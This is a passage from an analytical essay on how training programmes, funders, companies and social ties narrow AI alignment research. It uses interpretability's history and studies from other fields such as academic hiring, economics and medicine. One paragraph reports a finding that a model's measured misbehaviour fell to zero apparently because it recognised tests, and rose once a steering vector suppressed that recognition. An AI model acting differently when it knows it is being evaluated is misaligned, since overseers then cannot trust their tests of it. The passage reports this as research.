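The same reviewer repeated researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is weak, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway, which would make alignment a normal field. Wentworth answered that the problem was which work became popular, not how much of it was bad. That answer depends on the premise he declined to argue for in the post. Another reviewer gave the post +4 and found its account of recruitment insightful, but thought people could also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

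Wentworth's account of who the trainees are is less well supported. In the winter of 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had a doctorate or were working towards one, and another 30% had or were taking a master's degree. MATS replied that only about a fifth of fellows over four programmes were undergraduates. It listed student groups sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, though some applicants from those other sources may still have first heard about alignment at a student club. The figures also don't test the claim that the hardest problems need a physicist's training, and nobody seems to have checked whether physicists who take up alignment get further than other people.

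Some evidence fits the story of Alice and Bob. By the end of that winter's programme, over 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, and funding had become a bigger obstacle than at the start. A fellow in that position has good reason to choose a project that will yield a paper. Unusual and theoretical areas also seem to have a smaller share of jobs than of fellowship places, as we would expect if the Alices leave. But we would see the same gap if the Alices wanted to stay and nobody would hire them.

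### How mentors reproduce their own approach

MATS picks its mentors first and then lets them pick fellows for their own projects, mainly because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their research. The choice of mentors therefore affects the mix of topics more than any later decision about applicants. For early 2025, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS had room for about 80. The next round had 115 would-be mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page.

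Some fellows later become mentors. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as both, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which also has roots in the fellowship, was a mentor in winter 2023–24. If people who trained in one approach are even slightly more likely than others to come back and choose the next fellows, that approach will spread even if no one intends it to.

To see how fast this could happen, take an approach with half of a fellowship's places, so that its odds against everything else are 1 to 1. If each cycle raises those odds by 10%, then after *n* cycles:

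share = 1.1ⁿ ÷ (1 + 1.1ⁿ)

The share is 52% after one cycle, a change small enough to miss, but it reaches 62% after five cycles and 72% after ten. MATS now runs three cycles a year, so ten would take a little over three years, although a real loop would be slower because fellows need time to become mentors. The formula gives the same curve if no fellow returns and people on the other approaches quit sooner. A steadily rising share is therefore equally consistent with the mentor loop and the story of Alice and Bob.

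The people who run a programme can break the loop. After warning that it might "unintentionally steer" the field, MATS cut interpretability's share of its fellows by about half within a year. When choosing new mentors, it considered "exploration value", including whether an agenda might lead to a new approach to the whole problem. Decisions about a few dozen mentors were enough to change what a whole cohort studied, which gives the people who make them a good deal of influence. The advisers who help them rate would-be mentors are also established in the field, though, and could bring its existing preferences back in.

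MATS also mostly adds people to work already under way. In the winter of 2023–24, 74% of the mentors who answered a survey said mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing outside the fellowship anyway. The programme can expand an existing agenda, but most of these agendas would have existed without it.

### Funders and companies

In 2024, funders who already had plenty of talented applicants told MATS that they preferred independent proposals within established directions. yams and colleagues give as examples the topics for which Coefficient Giving had invited proposals and the agendas of MATS's own mentors. The number of fellows MATS can afford, in turn, depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. Funders and MATS thus reinforce each other's choices, and it is hard to say which of them leads.

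Their report, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, also defines the field as research mainly about the current kind of AI, so it was unlikely to find much demand for other work. In the discussion that followed, one critic wanted funders to support promising young people for three years without a fixed plan. A member of the MATS team doubted that this would work for people without a mentor, useful feedback or access to advanced models. Three years of funding would have suited Alice, though she might not have known what to work on.

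Access to models draws people towards companies. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. Some company employees reported having little more access than academics. But even if the belief is mistaken, it can still lead people to take company jobs and so to work on the companies' topics.

Companies can also discourage topics after hiring someone. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, and said the process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one anonymous person's account of one company. If such review is typical, it would narrow published research independently of courses or admissions, because it affects people who finished their training years ago.

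A broader charge is that company priorities changed what counts as alignment research. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, follows the change through three companies. Around 2018, several alignment researchers proposed schemes for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. In their engineering work, they and their colleagues then mostly trained models on human preferences, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training also makes a model much more pleasant to use, and therefore easier to sell.

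In 2021, John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. One argument for calling it an alignment project was that looking things up would make a model more honest. ChatGPT, which someone on the team described as "WebGPT minus the Web", inherited much of WebGPT's code. DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow as a way of improving alignment, and the post's author considers Sparrow important to Gemini's later development. Anthropic's first paper treated building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment directly.

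OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic put large efforts into human feedback when MATS was tiny or didn't exist, so fellowships can't have caused that concentration. All three companies had a commercial use for the result. But the social network among researchers could also explain it, because Geoffrey Irving took the approach from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and went on to lead Anthropic.

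The author regrets having trusted OpenAI's leadership too much, and often has to guess at other people's motives. Paul Christiano, who did some of the early work on training with human feedback, has argued that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT, since ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The author disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Even if Christiano is right about ChatGPT, the argument about concentration still holds, because a company will hire more people for safety work that also improves its product.

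### Friends and colleagues

Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff work in the same few buildings, share houses and date one another. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, came from leading AI companies, and METR has also hired from effective altruist funding and careers organisations. The Alignment Forum admits new members only once existing members trust them, and a job in alignment is not enough. Transformer argues that in such a setting people may mistake groupthink for truth and a few ideas can dominate.

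Much of this has an innocent explanation. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said that vetting a stranger takes far more work than messaging someone you know. A small field that other academics avoided for years would naturally become close-knit. To support the charge of groupthink, critics would have to show that researchers prefer worse ideas, not just that they are friends.

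Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more specific accusation. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The history is fairly well documented, so his claim can be compared with it.

### Interpretability as a test case

The most detailed account of that history comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, which supplies most of the earlier dates below.

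| Year | Research and jobs | Courses, fellowships and grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Language-processing researchers study what neural networks have learned, and start their own workshop | |
| 2020 | Chris Olah, at OpenAI, coins "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models | |
| 2021 | Members of the OpenAI group, now at Anthropic, turn to language models | MATS begins |
| 2022 | Researchers trace how GPT-2 chooses the right name in a sentence | Redwood finishes its first MLAB bootcamp |
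| 2023 | Anthropic publishes promising results on finding features in models | ARENA gives eight days to transformers and interpretability |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's team spends much of the year on the same method | Grants have reached millions of dollars; MATS plans to cut interpretability's share |
| 2025 | DeepMind's team announces a partial retreat | MATS's winter cohort has far fewer people doing interpretability |

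The courses didn't start the trend, because the research and the first jobs existed before ARENA or MATS. The first papers were by staff at OpenAI, so people were paid to do this work from early on. The evidence on hiring is incomplete, since nobody seems to have collected dated job advertisements.

The courses and guides did influence which version of the subject newcomers learned. Olah coined the term to distinguish the group's work from the usual way of explaining image models, which was to highlight the pixels that mattered most. The work was a new direction in image research, but in language research it largely continued what other people were already doing. The new community developed separately from those researchers. Many of its members came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, and MATS became a key point of entry. Until mid-2023, members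 mostly published on blogs and forums. Popular guides to the subject often began its history in 2021 or 2022.

Established language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded the specialist workshop, said one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching, which ARENA's participants practise, to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had used it in 2020. Ignoring the older literature could also lead to mistakes. Early users of probes, which are simple classifiers, had found that without careful comparisons a probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the newcomers' defence that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

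This is reasonably good evidence that the network favoured its own ideas. The newcomers gave little attention to similar work by outsiders, and whether a paper counted as "mechanistic" came to depend on who had written it. Nanda wrote in his guide that the area "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited for the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older tradition and might be expected to notice such slights, but they also credit the newcomers with popularising the whole subject.

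By 2024, many language-processing researchers had adopted the new label because students, grants and attention had moved to work under that label. They already had careers and had not come through the bootcamps, so money and popularity explain the change better than training does. *Unboxing the Black Box*, however, reports that academics have not widely taken up the term.

Experienced teams also followed a single company's lead. After Anthropic published its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a model's activity as a set of features, other groups quickly published many follow-up papers. The DeepMind researchers who took up the method had secure jobs at a rival company, so admissions criteria can't have pushed them into it. But fellows were not only following Anthropic, since Hoagy Cunningham's paper on the same method came out of a fellowship that same year.

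Interpretability is a less suitable test of Wentworth's complaint about easy problems. In the discussion of the post, Wentworth said that interpretability was much closer to what a healthy field would look like, and that it could plausibly deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as long. If so, people had reasons besides ease for choosing one of the most popular approaches in the field's recent history.

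### After DeepMind's retreat

Nanda (2025) gave a talk on December 1, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explaining a change of direction that the DeepMind team had announced the day before. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, writes that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now thought its most ambitious vision was probably dead.

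The team's reasons were mainly about results. Nanda, Smith and colleagues had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to perform better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, but this was mostly false. Six months after Anthropic's first results, they felt they had learned little about whether the method could fully explain a model. They concluded that it was useful for discovering unexpected things but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

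They were also impressed by how well a simple tool worked. In Anthropic's tests of its Sonnet 4.5 model, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

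A well-known team gave up its main method because the method had failed its tests, which supports the explanation that people follow what works, at least eventually. The team changed course only partly, since it still regards full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and wants to keep using its skills with models' internal activity. Arb Research estimated in its 2025 review that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on this more practical kind of interpretability.

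The new approach could favour quick results even more than the old one did. The DeepMind team judges its projects by experiment and aims to know within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is promising. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the work which survives will be whatever beats a simpler method on a measurement, rather than whatever produces understanding. Alice would do badly under a two-week limit. The team answers that researchers without such checks fool themselves, and its own year with sparse autoencoders is a fair example. It also accepts that a team with exceptional taste and early access to new models, such as one at Anthropic, can reasonably explore for longer, but few trainees have either advantage.

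Fellows changed direction along with their mentors. Several of the team's examples of its new approach are MATS projects it supervised, including one on why reasoning models outperform the models they are built from. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, is one of the announcement's eight authors. The same people were doing the research, supervising trainees and writing the exercises, so a mentor's change of mind could reach a new cohort within months, whether it corrected a mistake or followed a fashion.

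Training programmes responded at different speeds. MATS planned its cut more than a year and a half before DeepMind's announcement, while ARENA still gave about a week to interpretability in autumn 2026.

While interpretability was growing, the courses mostly followed the companies, which employed people to do it, published striking results, and attracted funders, academics and trainees. Courses probably sped up the growth by giving beginners an easy way to join in, as ARENA's designers suggested. They also taught many of those beginners a history that left out earlier work. When interpretability later declined, MATS, the largest fellowship, moved away from it before the best-known public retreat, which suggests that the people who choose mentors can lead a change. It is much less clear how far the wider field followed MATS, because DeepMind had its own reasons.

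### Tracking the people who missed out

The dates can rule something out as the first cause, but they can't measure how much a programme changes what its participants go on to study. To measure that, MATS would need to know what similar people did without the programme. It has asked fellows how they would otherwise have spent the winter of 2023–24. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%). The published answers don't include which topics they would have worked on.

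Comparing fellows with people on the waiting list would help here too, if MATS recorded every applicant's preferred topic on applying and checked what they were doing two years later. In an invented example, 30% of each group want to do interpretability when they apply, and two years later 45% of the fellows and 40% of the people on the waiting list are doing it. The programme would then account for about 5 points of the 15-point rise among fellows, and something in the wider field would account for the other 10.

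One cohort would be too small to detect this. With the 126 offers and 63 waiting-list places of summer 2026, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Pooling around ten cohorts of that size would reduce it to about 5 points, which would take a little over three years at three cohorts a year.

MATS's own change of policy allows a quicker test, because people who wanted to do interpretability in early 2025 had far fewer places open to them than similar people a year earlier. The fellowship has little influence over the field's direction if most of them found interpretability work elsewhere, but a lot if they switched to evaluations or control and stayed there. MATS could get even cleaner evidence by assigning applicants at random when two mentors in different areas want the same person and that person has no preference, then comparing what these fellows are researching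 a few years later.

These comparisons can test the story of Alice and Bob only if somebody also tracks the people who leave. Someone who drops a hard problem and moves into governance, or back to a software job, is missing from most surveys of alignment researchers and seldom writes up what went wrong. Short exit interviews could record what these people had worked on, how long they tried, and whether they stopped because they couldn't make progress or because the money ran out.

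## What happened in other fields that standardised training and hiring?

Nobody has yet followed alignment trainees long enough to measure how their training changed their research. Older fields have better records, which researchers have used to measure who gets hired, which topics spread and, in medicine, how many patients died.

### A few departments train most professors

In 2015, Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore published a study of more than 16,000 professors of computer science, business and history at 242 North American universities. They compared where each professor had earned a doctorate with where they worked. According to Clauset's (2015) article about the study, a quarter of the universities had trained 71% to 86% of the professors, depending on the field. In computer science, 18 of the 205 departments had trained half of the professors.

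The three researchers ranked departments by prestige, using the order in which the fewest people moved up between doctorate and job. Only 12% of computer scientists moved up. This ranking measures prestige only by success at placing graduates, so it can't show whether the top departments produce better researchers or better-connected ones. Farrell reports in *Academia is not a meritocracy* that the study did find employers favoured prestigious doctorates by more than differences in productivity would explain.

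The pattern extends beyond three fields. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covered 295,089 professors in 107 fields. About a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates. Wapman's team also shuffled the hires at random, keeping the number of people each university trained and hired the same. In 94 of the 107 fields, the real hierarchy was clearly steeper than the shuffled ones.

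The inequality also grew after hiring, as professors from universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year. The field in Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob narrows in the same way, through who stays as well as who gets in, though Wapman and colleagues don't establish why people left.

Professors' later job moves do little to change the hierarchy among universities. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) finds that the universities that dominate first appointments also tend to attract professors later in their careers, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two rankings. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) reports that a candidate's co-authors also help predict the prestige of a first job, even when the candidate's productivity and doctoral department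 are known. This information helps most for the most prestigious jobs, where candidates' credentials look alike. Co-authorship may be a proxy for who writes a candidate's references, and alignment employers similarly said they trusted a known colleague's opinion over a paper.

Most of these fields are much larger than alignment, but industrial engineering and operations research is similar in size, with 1,179 professors in the data used by *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026). Its departments form a clear hierarchy at the top but a fairly flat one below, largely because only 5% of the possible hiring links between departments exist. A ranking of alignment organisations would probably also show a few obvious leaders, with too few hires to separate the rest.

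By headcount, training in alignment could be more concentrated than in any of these fields. Among American professors with American doctorates, 13.8% trained at the five most common universities, while MATS alone may have trained nearly a fifth of the people in AI safety. But a fellowship is far shorter than a doctorate, and MATS's mentors have different research agendas, so MATS probably influences how people think less than its share of the field suggests.

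### Do topics travel with the people?

A department can take up a new topic by hiring someone who works on it, or its existing staff can read about it and start working on it. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish these two routes in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, using the papers of 2,583 computer scientists. They counted a topic as arriving through hiring if the department's first paper on it came from a new hire who already worked on it.

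Some newcomers will be first by coincidence. To estimate how many, the team shuffled the titles across all papers, kept each paper's publication year, and counted again.

| Topic | Arrived through hiring | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (rules for auctions and markets) | 48% | 21% | 27 points |
| Incremental computation (updating a result without starting again) | 39% | 20% | 19 points |
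| Topic modelling (finding themes in text) | 35% | 23% | 12 points |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% | 10 points |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% | 1 point |

Over all five topics, 88 of 241 adoptions (37%) came through hiring, but the last column is a better guide to how much hiring mattered. Hiring had an effect for four topics but not for deep learning, perhaps because deep learning was so popular that departments could hear about it without hiring anyone.

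Alignment ideas have spread both through reading and through researchers changing jobs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up sparse autoencoders after seeing Anthropic's results, whereas Geoffrey Irving brought work on human feedback to DeepMind when he moved there from OpenAI. Five topics are too few to support a general rule. If the pattern does hold, hiring matters most for specialised work that few people would pick up from reading, such as agent foundations. A lack of hiring would then hold back such work more than it would a fashionable topic.

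Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea would spread if it passed along each hiring link with probability *p*, their stand-in for the idea's quality. An idea's reach turned out to depend on a single quantity:

*p* ÷ −log(1 − *d*)

Here *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. The divisor is 0.105 for the top tenth and 0.693 for the fifth tenth, so an idea from the fifth tenth needs a *p* about 6.6 times as high as one from the top tenth to spread equally far. Very good ideas spread widely from most departments, and prestige mainly helped mediocre ones.

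The simulation probably exaggerates a leading alignment organisation's advantage. It treats hiring as the main way ideas spread, and even in the version with other routes, each department can pass an idea to only one extra place, chosen at random. Alignment researchers read the same few forums and company blogs, where an outsider's post can reach most of the field in a day. They may not take it as seriously as a post from Anthropic, and the simulation leaves out that kind of favouritism.

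### Economics agrees on what good work is

Economics has unusually uniform training for a social science. Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, cite a 1990 survey that found graduate education "amazingly similar" across doctoral programmes. Hiring is just as orderly, as most departments agree on a ranking of their own graduates and appoint a placement officer to promote them to employers.

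This resembles the standard assessment of fellows that alignment employers have asked for. It works in economics because economists largely agree about quality. When they sat on panels awarding fellowships across several disciplines, they applied more consistent standards than most of the other panellists. The judges in *TASTE* barely agreed about alignment proposals when they worked alone, so their ranking would be much less informative.

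Agreement among economists might reflect real consensus or control by an elite, and Fourcade's team think each can reinforce the other. Graduates of the top five economics departments made up 57.6% of authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which is edited at Harvard. The equivalent figure for the *American Journal of Sociology* was 35.4%.

In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) examined the job histories of economists hired by the top 35 American departments and found that papers in five leading journals strongly influenced who got tenure. Yet a substantial share of influential papers appeared elsewhere. They conclude that relying on the five journals encourages careerism over creativity. That is plausible, but job histories show less clearly what young economists would have studied under a different rule than what departments reward. Alignment has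 no tenure or equivalent group of five journals, and the nearest equivalent is the first-author conference paper that many fellowship applicants now have.

Economists also draw on other fields less than sociologists and political scientists do. In 1997, 81% of citations in economics journals were to work in the same field, compared with 52% in sociology journals and 59% in political science journals. In a 2006 survey, 57% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from one discipline, but only about 44 economists replied.

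Economists' methods changed despite this standardisation. In the 1970s, economists gained standing mainly through mathematical theory. By the 2000s, they gained it through careful attempts to separate cause from coincidence, including randomised trials, and citations to mathematics in the leading journals had almost disappeared. Fourcade and colleagues note that economists have also moved into topics such as family structure and political institutions, though usually with their own techniques and without citing the researchers already working on those topics. Newcomers to interpretability treated older language-processing research in much the same way, although they had no common doctorate.

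### American medicine before and after Flexner

In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a report on American medical schools in which he called most of them poor and some of them frauds. Many schools then closed, but *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) shows that many others had already closed before the report, so it can explain only some of the closures.

| Date | Event |
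|---|---|
| 1870s | Harvard lengthens its medical course and adds laboratory work |
| 1893 | Johns Hopkins requires a bachelor's degree for entry |
| 1904–1906 | The American Medical Association sets up a council on education, which surveys the schools |
| 1906 | The number of new graduates peaks at 5,700 a year |
| 1910 | Flexner's report |
| 1914 | 31 states refuse to license graduates of schools with the association's lowest grade |
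| 1921 | New graduates fall to 2,700 |

The number of medical graduates in the United States was already falling four years before the Flexner report. The report probably pushed some state legislatures to act, but leading medical schools had already set the new standard, and the American Medical Association was enforcing it.

Tighter entry requirements at medical schools kept some groups out more than others. Moehling's team used records of every medical school from 1893 to 1940 to compare schools that already required two years of college with those that didn't yet. The requirement cut women's share of enrolment by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of 5.7%. Other evidence suggested that the women had not been less able or worse prepared. Schools with many women were also more likely to close. By 1910, 67% of the schools where women made up at least a fifth of students in 1893–94 had closed,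 compared with 39% of the others.

Most Black medical schools in the United States closed after the 1910 Flexner report. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* counts seven such schools in 1910. Flexner dismissed five of them, and all five closed, leaving only Howard and Meharry. Enrolment had already been falling since about 1906, when schools began to require a four-year high-school diploma, which segregation kept many applicants from getting.

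Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated that the five schools would have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019. This assumes that all five would have survived and that each would have grown from an average of between 3 and 11 graduates a year to 100. If only the two still operating in 1912 had lasted, the estimate drops to between 10,587 and 13,403. These figures give a sense of how many doctors can be lost over a century when a school closes, but they don't isolate the effect of Flexner's report, since some of the schools might have failed anyway.

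Patients seem to have benefited from the closures on average. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties between 1900 and 1930 by how close they were to schools that closed, how many graduates those schools had produced, and when the schools closed. Nearby closures reduced the number of doctors per head by 4%. Infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, possibly because the missing doctors would have been badly trained. A county average can't show whether Black patients, who relied heavily on Black doctors, gained as much as white ones.

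Moehling and colleagues also cite evidence that early state licensing laws raised doctors' incomes and the quality of their work. Sociologists have long argued over whether entry barriers protect the public or existing practitioners, and these laws apparently protected both.

Alignment could easily repeat the harms of this reform without the benefits. American reformers had seen laboratory-based medicine work in Germany before they demanded it at home, and deaths were a rough measure of whether the reform worked. An alignment fellowship that raises its entry requirements can see at once whom it has excluded, but has no similar measure of whether the researchers it admits make AI safer. Medicine is also a weak guide to whether standards narrow research, because these studies measured who became a doctor and what happened to patients, not what medical researchers chose to study.

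### Did AI research as a whole become narrower?

The most direct measurement of a field's range comes from AI itself. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) used software to sort the abstracts of AI papers on a large public archive into 557 usable topics, then tracked how varied the papers were from year to year.

One of their measures would help with a problem in counting alignment research, where projects with different names may use the same methods. The Rao–Stirling index weights each pair of topics by how different they are:

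diversity = sum of *sᵢ* × *sⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ* over all pairs of topics

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the two topics' shares of the research, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, which is small for topics that often appear in the same paper. Suppose interpretability, evaluations and control each have a third of a field. If all three are completely different, with distances of 1, diversity is 0.67 (counting each pair in both directions). If interpretability and control use nearly the same methods, with a distance of 0.1, diversity falls to 0.47, although the shares haven't changed. Nobody seems to have calculated this for alignment.

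The diversity of topics in AI research as a whole rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off from about 2017 and declined on some measures. The field had stopped becoming more varied, but it had not shrunk to a few topics.

Research involving companies was less varied than other research on every measure. The researchers repeatedly compared 1,000 papers involving a company with 1,000 that didn't, so the number of papers in each group couldn't explain the gap. Companies concentrated on deep learning and its uses in language, vision, recommendations and advertising, while universities did relatively more on health, ethics and law.

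The evidence is weaker for the 188 individual organisations. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five of those estimates are clearly different from zero. Some leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, were in the narrowest group with Google and Microsoft, though with wide margins of error. Commercial ownership may therefore matter less than being at the front of the field, where people compete on the same problems with the same expensive equipment.

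These results cover papers only up to August 2020, before ChatGPT and before most alignment fellowships existed, so they can't show how varied AI research is today. They do show that a research field can stop diversifying without any standard route into it. Klinger and colleagues point to other pressures, such as the graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. These happened to suit deep learning, and money, data and software then accumulated around that method. Alignment researchers study the systems that resulted, so some of their concentration on language models would have happened whatever the bootcamps taught.

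### How similarity comes to look like merit

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite professional service firms and observed a hiring committee at work. She found that these employers wanted competent candidates who also resembled them in hobbies, experiences and manner, and that they often cared more about this resemblance than about productivity. At law firms, more than 70% of the evaluators named fit as the most important criterion in interviews, according to *Playmates vs. Professionals*, a trade-press account of the research in Chief Learning Officer.

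The interviewers may have come to sincerely believe that candidates who shared their interests were stronger. Firms told them to look for fit. They also understood backgrounds like their own better, and so gave them more credit. They got excited about candidates they had something in common with, so they argued harder for them when the committee met.

Alignment employers could make the same mistake even if they care nothing about hobbies. An interviewer who came into the field through LessWrong will easily follow a candidate who uses its vocabulary, and may mistake that ease for clear thinking by the candidate. It is harder to say when this is unfair than it is in law, where a shared love of squash has no bearing on the work, because a shared view of how AI could go wrong may well affect which experiments someone chooses. Technical tests reduce the problem when employers assess programming,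 but much less when they assess research taste.

Interviews and observation are good evidence of how employers decide, but they don't show that people hired for fit did worse work. A firm might benefit from colleagues who get on. But hiring for fit could still hurt a research group, because people who find the same things obvious will also tend to miss the same mistakes.

### What common standards made possible

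Medicine is the clearest example of how a standard can help outsiders. In the nineteenth century, only a quarter of the doctors who took the entrance examination for the army or navy medical service passed it, and ordinary patients had no such test to help them judge a doctor. By 1914, a licence in most states at least meant that a new doctor hadn't come from a school with the lowest grade. This gave people better grounds for trusting doctors, though none of these studies measured public trust.

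Shared methods also let researchers check and extend one another's work. Feynman diagrams, a way of drawing and calculating how particles interact, spread through physics partly because universities hired a small group of postdoctoral researchers from one institution. Physicists who learned the technique could use it on their own problems. Economists commonly insist on a clear research design, so a reader can ask how a causal claim might be wrong, even on an unfamiliar topic. ARENA's exercises do something similar on a small scale by teaching people to rerun a well-known experiment and notice if it fails.

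A shared method can even widen the range of questions a field studies. AI research diversified fastest in the years after 2012, as many researchers took up deep learning. Klinger's team found the same pattern when they sampled an equal number of papers from each year to allow for the field's growth. Work on vision and language expanded, as did work on privacy, security, robotics and the social effects of AI. Symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules, lost ground.

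## When does a narrower agenda harm a field, and when does it help?

A shared method can help a field, as when AI researchers took up a wider range of topics while converging on deep learning. It can also leave everyone stuck on the same wrong idea. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to work out when to expect each outcome, and computer scientists have asked a similar question about employers who all rely on one ranking of applicants.

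Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, which gives each of them the better chance, or guess at the structure by building models. Every chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, and the group never solves the problem, because in this case only model-building would have worked. The group would have done better if a few members had used the less promising method.

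### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B. If *n* people work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ). If *n* people work on B, it succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ). The 0.6 and 0.3 are ceilings, the chance that each method can work at all. The part in brackets is the chance that *n* people would get a workable method to succeed, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. If the two methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

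1 − (1 − chance for A) × (1 − chance for B)

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.090 | 0.614 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.153 | 0.632 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.551 | 0.197 | **0.639** |
| 6 | 4 | 0.529 | 0.228 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.624 |

The best split is seven people on A and three on B, although A is twice as promising. The tenth person on A raises the group's chance of success by only 0.007, while the same person working alone on B would raise it by 0.038.

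Researchers who each want to work on the method more likely to succeed won't reach that split. With seven people on A and three on B, B has a 0.197 chance of success, while A would have a 0.565 chance if one more person joined it. All three therefore move to A, and nobody has a reason to go back, because a person working alone on B would have only a 0.09 chance of success.

Kitcher found that less noble motives could produce a better result. Suppose each method has a prize, and everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten people work on A, each has a 5.8% chance of winning, but a person who switched to B would have a 9% chance, so one person moves, and then a second. A third would have a 6.6% chance on B, compared with 7.1% on A, so the group settles with eight people on A and two on B, which gives it a 0.632 chance of success.

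The first person to make a scientific discovery usually gets nearly all the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this custom as a way of distributing researchers among programmes to benefit society as much as possible. How well it does this depends on the details of the reward. If the two methods compete for a single prize, and each is equally likely to win it when both succeed, only one of the ten researchers moves to B and the group's chance of success is 0.614. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that rewarding only the first discovery discourages people from repeating experiments, so the defence of the rule holds only if published findings are mostly sound.

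Alignment researchers have less incentive to leave a crowded area than the scientists in Kitcher's prize model. Kitcher assumed that anyone could recognise a correct answer once it was found, but no experiment today could show that a method will keep a much more capable model safe. The usual reward in alignment is a job, and a popular agenda can offer more jobs as it grows. A fellow who leaves a crowded area may therefore have worse odds of being paid to do research, whereas in the prize model leaving improves a scientist's odds of winning.

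### When it is better to stay together

Spreading out is worthwhile in this example because A is crowded. If the group has four or fewer people, they should all work on A, and trying B makes sense only once there is a fifth person. How concentrated a field should be therefore changes as it grows, and the case for unusual approaches is stronger with 600 researchers than it was with 150.

A deadline has much the same effect as a shortage of people. In the example, each person has a 30% chance of getting a workable method to succeed. If a deadline cuts this to 5%, putting all ten people on A gives a 0.241 chance of success, while putting seven on A and three on B gives 0.216. Ten people are too few to come close to exhausting A, so each extra person is still most useful there. This assumes that the deadline affects both methods equally. If B were quicker, some people should still work on it.

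Some methods achieve nothing until a minimum number of people work on them. If both methods need at least four, three people on B achieve nothing, and the seven-and-three split gives 0.551, which is worse than putting everyone on A. But a six-and-four split still gives 0.637. Everyone should work on A only when the minimum reaches six, because the group then can't staff both methods.

A minimum team size also makes it harder for researchers to spread out without coordination, because the first person to leave A achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can move a whole group together. In this example, four people who moved together would each have a 5.7% chance of a prize, compared with 5.8% if they stayed, so a funder would have to offer them only a little extra. In a fellowship, a mentor with several fellows can do the same as the director.

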